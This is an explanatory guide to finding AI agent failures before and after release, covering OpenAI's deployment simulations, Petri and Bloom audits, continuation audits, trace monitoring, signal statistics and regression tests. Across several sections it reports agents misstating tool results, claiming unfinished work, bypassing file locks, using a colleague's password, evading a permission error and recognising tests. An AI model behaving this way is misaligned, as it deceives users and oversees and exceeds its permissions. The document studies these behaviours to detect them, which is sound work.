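| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have done work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
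| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

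OpenAI already had a fixed suite for nine of the behaviours, built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, the real rates of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the suite in 7 (54%). Four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the suite got two. Three of the suite's six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a 0% failure rate on the suite, so that part of it had saturated and could not show a change.

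The simulation had more trouble beating the simple guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. It was no better overall on the statistical score that the researchers had chosen in advance. A team doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those. But the simulation often gave warning that a behaviour was about to become more common, which the no-change guess can never do.

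The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, but they improved the simulation after the model came out and registered a second set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them. The first set did not beat the fixed suite by a statistically significant margin. The second did, but the researchers later corrected an error that had made the suite look worse. They advise against treating the remaining advantage as a confirmed result.

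To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period of use. The openings then came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from there, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

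### What the audit found

The evidence that the method can discover a new behaviour comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not run the simulation before that release. When the researchers simulated the release afterwards, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have learned of it in time had it run the simulation beforehand. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common. With GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour, so there was apparently nothing for a simulation to discover.

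The researchers also calculated how common a new behaviour would have to be for that audit to find it. They assumed that the audit catches any new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in one response in 35,000 would produce about 20 examples on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The assumption would fail for a fault too subtle for the audit to recognise, however often it occurred.

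Replayed conversations look like real use to the model, which matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of ordinary tests, including SWE-bench. The researchers also found unprompted reasoning about graders or oversight in 0.12% of real responses, 0.08% of simulated ones and 76% of responses on a set of tests for cheating.

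The ordinary tests were easy for the model to recognize as tests, though. The signs mentioned in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. A suite written to resemble real requests would probably be harder to spot.

### Simulating an agent's tools

All these results come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An agent is harder to replay because its next step may depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. A team also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, since the model might do the damage the team is trying to predict.

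Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to produce the tool results. They gave it the original conversation, so that an identical call could return an identical result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent.

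A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and chose which it judged to be real. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

A realistic result can still be wrong, since `issue_refund` could believably return either "paid" or "queued". A better check is to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and see whether it misbehaves as often as it did originally. OpenAI reports that the rates agreed, "just about, within error bars", but the sample included only sessions for which the company had a complete copy of the code. The original conversation is also a less useful guide when the new model takes different steps from the old one, which is often when unexpected behaviour would appear.

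### Using public conversations

The method needs a large store of recent conversations, which outside researchers usually don't have. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates in real use.

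The forecasts were rough but informative. For 95% of them, the error was at most a factor of about 11. On the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both WildChat and recent private data, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use.

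WildChat was much less reliable for the behaviours that matter most for agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six of these, including false claims about tools and about finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. To forecast an agent's behaviour, an outside auditor needs a public collection of agent sessions that somebody has checked against private data in the same way.

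### What replay can miss

Rare behaviours are what this kind of testing most clearly misses. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing even one. A smaller company has less data, so a failure must be more common for it to be detected. If the shop replays 15,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 5,000, by the 3/n rule.

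The openings also come from conversations with an older model, so they contain its replies and requests that users expected it to be able to handle. The long-running OpenAI model described earlier got around restrictions because it kept working after its predecessors would have given up. It might never have done so in a test that used openings from short sessions with those predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that old openings caused only modest errors across the GPT-5 series, but they warn against assuming the same when a model gains new abilities. Releasing the model to a few users first would show how people use it, but would put those users at some risk.

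Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, to decide whether a model has knowingly presented something false as true, a grader needs evidence that the model knew it was false. If future models reveal less of their reasoning in writing, forecasts that depend on these graders will get worse. OpenAI therefore recommends using the method alongside adversarial tests, in which people try to provoke rare and serious failures.

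### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that can test another model in situations no user has yet created. It invents a scenario, writes the user's messages, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher gives the auditor a short brief, called a seed instruction. For the refund agent, this might be: "A customer has lost access to her account and wants a refund paid to a new card. Try to talk the agent out of the identity check." The auditor creates an order and a customer, then adapts to the agent's answers. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other concerning behaviour.

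Petri is therefore more open-ended than a fixed suite. The seed sets the starting scenario, but the conversation may go somewhere the seed's writer did not expect, and the judge scores many kinds of behaviour at once. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 seeds brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse among 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and ran each one with two auditors, giving 362 transcripts per model.

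The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and they don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use. If more of the seeds tempt a model to deceive, its deception score will tend to rise, and Anthropic calls the number of such seeds "largely arbitrary". Sheahan and Carroll checked one comparison between models by asking GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in responses to 10,000 WildChat openings. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs.

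That is a surprisingly close match between a set of everyday chats and a tool built to provoke serious misconduct. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well under pressure. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, a good overall score would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right.

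Petri's main weakness is that its scenarios often look invented. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one real, and asked it which was the test. In scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task, the judge mistook the Petri transcript for the real one only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to work with raised this to 32.8%. The added realism did not significantly change how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

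Real materials help less when the story is implausible. In another scenario, the tested model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, these transcripts were almost never mistaken for real ones. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials brought it to 19.3%. Realism can also make a test less effective. Petri 2.0 reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, partly by making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models then failed to notice those opportunities.

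Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people will see Petri's results as independent. Version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish for testing a model inside the harness it will be used with. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how Dish works for coding agents such as Claude Code. The harness runs normally while Dish intercepts the messages between it and the model, so the model sees its usual instructions and tools. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor still makes up most of the tool results, so the model could notice a file or an error message that makes no sense.

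### Measuring a behaviour once it has a name

After Petri has found a worrying behaviour, a team will want to know how easily it occurs. Anthropic built a second tool, Bloom, to measure this, and Petri 3.0 includes a link to it. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher begins by describing one behaviour, such as "tells the customer that a queued refund has been paid". One model works out what the description covers, and another invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. A third acts out the scenarios with the tested model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

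To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits, one at a time, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found by reading the transcripts that the model promoted itself about as much without the instruction. On 40 transcripts the researchers had scored by hand, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order.

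A Bloom score can depend heavily on which model acts out the scenarios. In one test, a model was instructed to become more and more peppy during a conversation. With most models in the user's role, it scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 the gap was only about 1 point. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask anyone who quotes a Bloom score to publish the settings with it. Like a Petri score, it measures behavior in invented scenarios, so it may be far from the rate among real customers.

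### Continuing a real session

A newer method starts from a real session and has an auditor continue it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 sessions from a public collection of work with coding agents and had a language model choose a natural stopping point in each. An auditor then wrote the next few user messages and tool results, steering the agent towards a temptation, and judges scored only what happened after the stopping point. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. In another, its password failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. In the last, the user only asked questions, and the agent was not supposed to change anything.

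The continued sessions were hard to tell from real ones. When they were compared with other real sessions, the judge picked them as the real one 42% of the time, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that Petri invented from scratch. Across all 900 runs, no model said outright that it was in a test, and five raised a suspicion. However, the realism comparison used only ten of the 100 sessions, so it is weak evidence about unusual kinds of work.

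Of the three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use the colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around the lock, and Kimi K3 to treat a question as an order. When the researchers added a written rule against bypassing file protections, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing them, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. The rates varied far more between scenarios, from 1% to 94% of runs, than between models.

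Because the auditor can write up to three rounds of messages, this method can reveal behaviour that takes more than one exchange to develop. It also needs no private data. But each scenario targets a behaviour the researchers had already thought of, so the method is mainly a more realistic way to measure known faults.

### Searching traces from tests

A team that runs a fixed suite may look only at the grades, but it can also search the saved traces for faults that the graders were not designed to catch. With Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, the user describes what to look for in ordinary words, a language model finds matching passages in the traces, and the tool groups similar ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on many public benchmarks, also uses a language model to inspect its logs.

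The shop could search for every run in which the agent told a customer something that its tools had not reported. This would cover the "queued" refund as well as invented delivery dates and loyalty schemes, so a broad search can uncover faults nobody had listed. The method takes little extra work because the runs have already taken place. Sharma, Barke and Zorn used this kind of search to find the broken rules in runs with perfect scores.

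However, searching the traces can find only faults that the test tasks triggered. If no task involves a gift card, a model reading the traces won't find any gift-card faults. The model may also miss a fault or report one that isn't there, and a team has to check a sample by hand to know how often this happens.

### Forecasting what the sample is too small to show

Even a good sample of realistic conversations usually contains far fewer than an agent will have after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour across the larger number from the smaller sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Because a model's output can vary for the same request, each request has its own probability of producing a given behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

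They found that these highest probabilities grow regularly as the number of requests increases. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 different requests and estimates for each how often the agent would skip the identity check. The riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The value of −ln p has therefore fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. If it continues to fall by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is:

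| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

So among 100,000 customers, the shop should expect at least one request that has about a one in eight chance of making the agent skip the check, although the highest chance it saw in testing was one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample instead of using two points, but the principle is the same.

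They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all their experiments on the single riskiest request, including some with only 100 test requests, they came that close in 72% of cases. Forecasts that are too low give a team false confidence, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

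The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. If customers start asking for something new, the shop's fitted line no longer applies. The result also depends on only ten requests, so a different sample could change it a lot.

For an agent, the main practical obstacle is the number of runs needed to estimate such small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated runs by reading off the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful answer. But an agent that makes ten tool calls can skip the identity check in many different ways, so the shop would have to run each request many times. Running each of 1,000 requests 1,000 times would take a million runs to forecast one fault that the shop already knew to look for.

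## How are issues found in live use?

The shop's gift-card fault began after the agent had gone live, so the evidence was in the live traces. To find the fault, the shop has to record the right details, compute signals from them, notice a change and work out which fault caused it. It can then repair the fault and write a test for it. Much of the published advice on doing this comes from companies that sell monitoring software, and little of it includes measurements.

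### What a trace has to contain

Monitoring companies use the word "trace" in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, is developing a shared vocabulary for AI systems.

Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span also stores the identity of the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives names to the kinds of operation. An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's whole run, a `chat` span covers one call to a model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. A subagent has its own `invoke_agent` span below that of the agent that started it. A simplified trace of one gift-card refund might look like this:

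| Span | Started by | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent refund-agent` | The customer's message | 16 s | Agent's name and version, conversation ID |
| 2. `execute_tool lookup_order` | 1 | 0.2 s | Kettle, $60, gift card |
| 3. `invoke_agent courier-research` | 1 | 7 s | Question about the courier's rules on damage |
| 4. `execute_tool read_page` | 3 | 4 s | The courier's published rules |
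| 5. `execute_tool verify_identity` | 1 | 0.6 s | Identity confirmed |
| 6. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1 | 0.4 s | "queued" |
| 7. `chat` | 1 | 2 s | "We have refunded your $60" |

An engineer can see from the tree that the subagent took 7 of the 16 seconds and that the subagent, not the main agent, read the courier's page. If the subagent ran on another company's servers, the shop might see span 3 but nothing below it. The conventions also include an `invoke_workflow` span, which groups the runs of several agents that work together.

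The fault is in the last two rows, but the shop might not have stored their content. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the conventions cover the model's name and the amount of text it processed, but recording the content of prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results is optional. Without that content, span 6 would show a 0.4-second call with no error, whether the result was "paid" or "queued".

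OpenTelemetry warns that the content is likely to include personal data, which is a good reason to leave it out. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar suggest looking for customers who agree to share their traces, or removing sensitive details before storing the rest. Somebody then has to check that the redaction tool removed those details and kept the behaviour under review. The shop can delete a customer's name and address, but it needs to keep the payment method and the word "queued".

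It also needs a way to link conversations. The monitoring company Honeycomb requires the same conversation ID on every span of a conversation. But the frustrated gift-card customers were writing in for the second time, and the agent had made its mistake in their first conversation, which had a different ID. An engineer can connect the two conversations only if the shop also records something they share, such as the order number.

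The vocabulary is unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of August 21. Earlier versions also made changes, such as replacing the label `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). After such a change, a chart that still uses the old label can drop to zero without any error. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The shop could tell which by comparing the number of refunds in its traces with the number in the payment provider's records.

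### Computing signals

Gollapalli and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, which count or measure events, from implicit signals, which depend on what somebody meant. The refund agent's team might use these:

| Signal | How to compute it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors (explicit) | Count spans with an error code | "queued" is not an error |
| Response time and cost (explicit) | Add up times and amounts of text | A slower run may be a more careful one |
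| Retries (explicit) | Count repeated calls with the same arguments | Checking an order's status twice may be sensible |
| Refusal (implicit) | Small classifier | The shop's policy requires some refusals |
| Frustration (implicit) | Keywords or small classifier | Some unhappy customers stay polite |
| Unfinished task (implicit) | Language model as judge | The agent may wrongly claim to have finished |

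Keyword matching is the way to compute an implicit signal with the least computation. Koticha, Raindrop's chief executive, described a file that he said came from leaked source code for Claude Code. He said it marks a user's message as negative if the message contains an expression such as "this sucks" or "horrible". This method misses a customer who writes "I'm still waiting for my money", and an English list misses complaints in Spanish. Koticha argues that a rise in the total can still be informative when many matches are wrong or missing. That holds only if the list keeps missing about the same share of complaints. If the shop opens a Spanish website, the keyword rate may fall while frustration rises.

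A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can recognise more ways of saying the same thing. Koticha prefers classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer is frustrated, to those that score a reply from one to ten. If the definition stays the same, the team knows what a rise in the rate of yes answers means. Husain and Shankar also recommend yes-or-no answers, partly because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4.

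A general language model is easier to set up as a judge, because the team can describe the fault in ordinary words. Koticha estimates that running one on every output could roughly double a company's spending on AI, although an audience member said his own company could afford it. Husain and Shankar suggest running cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. They also recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples by hand for each type of failure, so the team can compare the judge's answers with an expert's.

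Hylak advises teams to write classifiers as ordinary code wherever they can. A few lines can find every trace with a failed tool call or the same call repeated several times. Code could also find every refund that came back as "queued", but only if the team already knew that the word mattered. Broad signals such as frustration are useful because they can rise before anyone knows the cause.

### Asking the agent to report on itself

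An agent may process information that never reaches its developers. For example, it may note in its reasoning that a tool keeps failing, then find another way and give the user a normal answer. Gollapalli and colleagues try to capture such information by giving the agent a reporting tool and telling it to use the tool before its final answer. A report can be a short message sent directly to the team's chat channel.

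One example is the coding agent that used a shell command to get around a permission error. The agent reported that it had done so because the writing tool had failed, so the developer could decide whether the workaround was acceptable. From the final answer alone, the developer might have learned only that the file existed.

How often an agent files such reports depends on the wording of the reporting tool. Gollapalli found that agents filed fewer reports when the tool had a name such as "unsafe bash use", perhaps because the model didn't classify its workaround as unsafe. A tool named "report", for sending a short note to the agent's creators, worked better. Reports were fairly rare unless the agent was instructed to use the tool. These are his impressions from experiments, and he gives no rates.

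Gollapalli recommends a separate classifier for unsafe behaviour, because an agent may not report its own misconduct. He considers self-reports better suited to missing abilities. If customers keep asking the refund agent to change a delivery address and it has no tool for that, it has little reason to hide that. But self-reports probably wouldn't have revealed the gift-card fault, because the agent treated "queued" as "paid" and so didn't detect a problem.

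### Detecting a change

Suppose that 4% of the shop's sessions normally show frustration, and today the figure is 5% of 5,000 sessions. Even if nothing has changed, the daily figure will vary by chance. The standard error measures the usual size of that variation:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 5,000) = 0.28 percentage points

The rise of one percentage point is therefore 3.6 standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce. With only 200 sessions, the standard error would be 1.4 points, so the same rise would be 0.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a rise at least that large on roughly one day in four. On the day of the gift-card fault, the rate reached 7%, which over 5,000 sessions would be almost 11 standard errors above normal.

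This calculation treats the 4% baseline as exact. Suppose the shop compares today only with yesterday, when 4% of another 5,000 sessions showed frustration. Yesterday's figure is uncertain too, so the rise is only 2.4 standard errors. A longer baseline is more precise, but it may include days when the product or its users were different.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent and that the rate varies from day to day only by chance. But a courier strike can annoy hundreds of customers at once, and Mondays may differ from Sundays. If such causes normally move the rate by about half a point, the combined standard error is √(0.28² + 0.5²) = 0.57 points, and the rise is only 1.7 standard errors. A team should therefore check how much its signals varied on past days before relying on the formula.

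A poor detector makes a change harder to see. If the keyword list catches a fifth of frustrated customers and never matches a satisfied one, a rise from 4% to 5% appears as a rise from 0.8% to 1%. Over 5,000 sessions, that rise is 1.6 standard errors, compared with 3.6 for a perfect detector. A product with more sessions could still detect it. A detector's errors matter less for tracking a rate than for judging a single trace, provided the error rates stay the same from day to day.

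Looking at smaller groups of sessions can make a problem much easier to detect. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 sessions involve gift cards, and frustration among those customers jumps from 4% to 24%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate rises to 5%. Within the gift-card group, the jump is 16 standard errors. Gollapalli and colleagues similarly recommend comparing signals by what users are trying to do, because a fault may affect only one kind of request.

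But each extra group adds signals to watch. Twenty signals in each of 25 groups make 500. Chance moves a signal by more than three standard errors in either direction about 0.27% of the time, so if the team checks all 500 once a day, it should expect:

500 × 0.0027 ≈ 1.4 false alarms a day

Raising the threshold to four standard errors reduces false alarms to about one a month. The team would then need over 6,100 sessions to detect the rise from 4% to 5%. If several signals depend on the same sessions, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms tend to arrive together.

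Husain and Shankar recommend calculating a confidence interval and investigating when its lower end crosses a threshold. For a rate of 5%, the 95% interval is about 4.4% to 5.6% with 5,000 sessions and about 2% to 8% with 200. If the shop's threshold were 4%, it would investigate the result from 5,000 sessions but not the one from 200.

Koticha argues that a change can be worth investigating before it is statistically significant. In his experience, signals become useful at a few hundred events, when there are too many interactions to read them all. An engineer might spend ten minutes investigating a small rise in frustration and find that a tool has stopped working. Investigating is reasonable when it takes little effort, but the team shouldn't conclude from a small rise that a new version is worse.

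Some faults don't show up in any of the signals. If the agent invents a delivery date and the customer believes it, the customer doesn't sound frustrated and no tool fails. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some randomly chosen traces in every review. They suggest reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mostly unusual ones, and at least 100 new ones in a larger review every two to four weeks. If a fault affects 2% of sessions, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance, though the reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

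### From an anomaly to an issue

When frustration rises, the team needs to know what the affected conversations have in common. Scott Clark, whose company Distributional sells tools for this, describes one approach in TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026). Software converts each trace into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar traces getting similar lists. It can then group similar traces into clusters, even if nobody has defined what counts as a fault.

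Clusters are a good way to choose varied traces to read, and Husain and Shankar use them for that. Hylak warns against treating a cluster as an issue. A cluster of "price problems" could contain conversations in which the agent quoted the wrong price and others in which it miscalculated a refund. Both are about money, but they may have different causes and need different repairs. Suppose the cluster had these contents in two successive weeks:

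| Fault | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price quoted | 180 | 90 |
| Refund miscalculated | 20 | 110 |
| Whole cluster | 200 | 200 |

The total has not changed, although one fault has become more than five times as common. Cluster boundaries can also move when the software runs on new traces, which makes it hard to tell when a problem began. And the software can't determine which differences matter to the company. One shop might treat wrong prices for shoes and kettles as a single issue, while another might need them separated because a different team handles each.

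An issue therefore needs a definition that somebody can apply to any trace. For the gift-card fault, it could be "`issue_refund` returned 'queued', and the agent told the customer that the shop had paid." Gollapalli and colleagues describe a similar step, in which the team searches for a problem in ordinary words, reads the matching conversations, and trains a yes-or-no classifier on them. The team can then run the classifier on older traces to see when the problem started.

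In the workshop, Koticha said that Raindrop's software automatically applied a new signal to the previous couple of days. That would show the start of a fault that began yesterday. If a fault began three weeks ago, the chart would show it at a steady rate from the first day, and the team would have to search further back to find the start.

For every issue, Hylak wants to know when it started and how many users it affects. If the team knows the start date, it can look for whatever changed at that time. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, cites an estimate from Google's handbook on running software that about 70% of outages result from changes to a live system. The team's list of changes should include those made by suppliers, since the shop itself had changed nothing on the Monday when the gift-card fault began.

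When a team can't fix every issue, the number of users each one affects helps it choose between them. Hylak contrasts a fault that affects three users with one that affects 100,000. Counting users is better than counting traces, since one angry customer may write 40 times. The team can also track the share of all users affected, to tell whether an issue is becoming more common or the product just has more users.

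These two facts don't measure how serious an issue is. If the agent has refunded three impostors because it skipped the identity check, the shop should probably fix that before a spelling mistake that 10,000 people have seen. Hylak notes that a product with five users may provide critical information.

### Grouping conversations without reading them all

Reading traces may conflict with users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio, described in a 2024 paper, was an early system for studying many conversations without people reading them. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, so an analyst sees only descriptions of larger groups.

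The shop might learn this way that a few hundred customers are asking about gift-card refunds they haven't received. But if the summaries omitted the tool results, the analyst wouldn't know that the refunds were queued. A minimum group size also hides rare faults. If the shop leaves out every group with fewer than 50 customers, it won't see the three impostors, however serious the case.

Clio relies on a language model to leave out private details, and the model may make a mistake. Later work has sought stronger privacy guarantees. Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, uses differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results, partly by adding random noise. This protects individual customers but makes faults that appear in only a few conversations harder to detect.

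### Can agents do the investigating?

Companies increasingly use other agents to find issues. Hylak argues that agents are very bad at finding anomalies but can investigate those already found. He recommends using ordinary code to detect changes such as a sudden rise in the use of a keyword, then asking an agent to explain them. Gollapalli and colleagues describe an agent that works this way. It checks the signals each day, and when one rises sharply, it searches the traces for a cause.

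For the gift-card fault, the agent would start with the specific question of why frustration rose on Tuesday. It could compare frustrated customers with the rest and find that far more of them had paid by gift card. It could then look up their earlier conversations by order number and notice the word "queued". Without that question, it would have to search 5,000 sessions for anything odd, and many harmless sessions look odd.

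Anthropic's engineers report better results. In a passage that Congdon quotes, they describe "superfans", copies of Claude that each watch the health of one part of their software. Each superfan looks for anything strange and can read that part's logs and measurements. The engineers also have ordinary alerts, but they say those seem crude compared with the superfans, which detect subtle and new problems.

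Neither side reports how many faults the agents found or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. Anthropic also sells the model that its engineers praise, and Raindrop sells software that detects anomalies for agents to investigate. Both accounts may be right, because the tasks differ. A superfan watches one component, has its logs and charts, and can learn what is normal for it. Hylak is talking about an agent searching a large number of conversations. A cache that suddenly takes twice as long is also easier to recognise as abnormal than a polite but false sentence about a refund.

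Congdon's prototype combines the two approaches. One agent reads a program's code and writes a monitoring plan, which ordinary code carries out. When a measurement crosses a limit, another agent investigates and can call in a person. He found that this gave cleaner signals and used much less computation than having an agent do all the monitoring. He reports that it detected faults in systems he knew nothing about, but doesn't say how many. He also notes that a person who knows a system well may still be faster in some cases.

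An agent could therefore propose that the shop's team compare what customers hear about refunds with what the payment provider records, and ordinary code could run that comparison every hour. This check would find the fault only after customers had heard the wrong answer, whereas OpenAI's monitor of whole trajectories can pause a session.

### Releasing the repair

The shop can fix the gift-card fault by telling the agent that "queued" means the refund is awaiting approval. But the new instruction could make the agent so cautious that it tells credit-card customers to wait for approval as well.

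A staged release limits the damage from such mistakes. The shop gives the new version to some users, keeps the old version for a control group, and compares the same signals in both. Every trace must record which version produced it. Gollapalli and colleagues write that the shop's own software usually decides who gets which version, while the monitoring software only compares the results.

A small first stage can catch only common faults quickly. If 1% of the shop's 5,000 daily sessions use the new version, it handles 50 sessions a day. A fault that occurs in one session in ten is almost certain to appear on the first day, but one that occurs in one session in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing that day.

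Koticha showed an example in which frustration was 37% with an old version of the instructions and 9% with a new one, but the example doesn't include the number of sessions. With 100 sessions in each group, the difference would be about 5 standard errors. With 10 in each, it would be 1.6, and chance could explain it. The groups must also be similar, because if the new version went mainly to experienced users, they might have been less frustrated anyway. The agent in the example also used its tools more often, which could mean it was checking its work or wasting effort.

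Comparisons get harder when a team changes many things at once. An audience member at the workshop described about ten people changing an agent platform every day, with many features switched on for some users and off for others. Five such features have 32 possible combinations, so the shop would have only about 156 sessions a day for each combination. If the shop assigns each feature at random, it can still compare all sessions that have a feature with all those that don't. But it will struggle to detect a fault that occurs only when two or three particular features are on together.

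The shop also has no good reason to leave half its gift-card customers with an agent it knows gives false information. It could give all of them the repaired version at once and use a control group only among other customers, to check for side effects. If the next 300 queued refunds produce no false claims, the remaining failure rate is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule.

Koticha also proposed, but did not demonstrate, a more automatic process in which an agent finds an issue, writes a repair, tests it on some users and uses the results to try again. The software would still have to wait for enough users to try each repair, and the shop would have to decide which changes need a person's approval.

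### Turning the failure into a test

After the repair, the team can turn one of the failed traces into a regression test. The team copies the customer's request, the order and the result "queued", and replaces personal details with invented ones. The test passes only if the agent says that the refund is awaiting approval. Husain and Shankar advise using code for such checks where possible, because the team will run them often. If the right answer can be worded in many ways, the team may need a language model as judge.

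The old version of the agent should fail the new test. If it passes, the test may not reproduce the fault, or the fault may not occur on every run. An agent that makes the mistake in 30% of runs will pass a single trial 70% of the time, but ten trials have a 97% chance of exposing it.

The team should also add a matching task in which `issue_refund` returns "paid" and the agent must say so. Otherwise, an agent that described every refund as awaiting approval would pass. Husain and Shankar similarly recommend giving each automatic check some examples that should pass and some that should fail.

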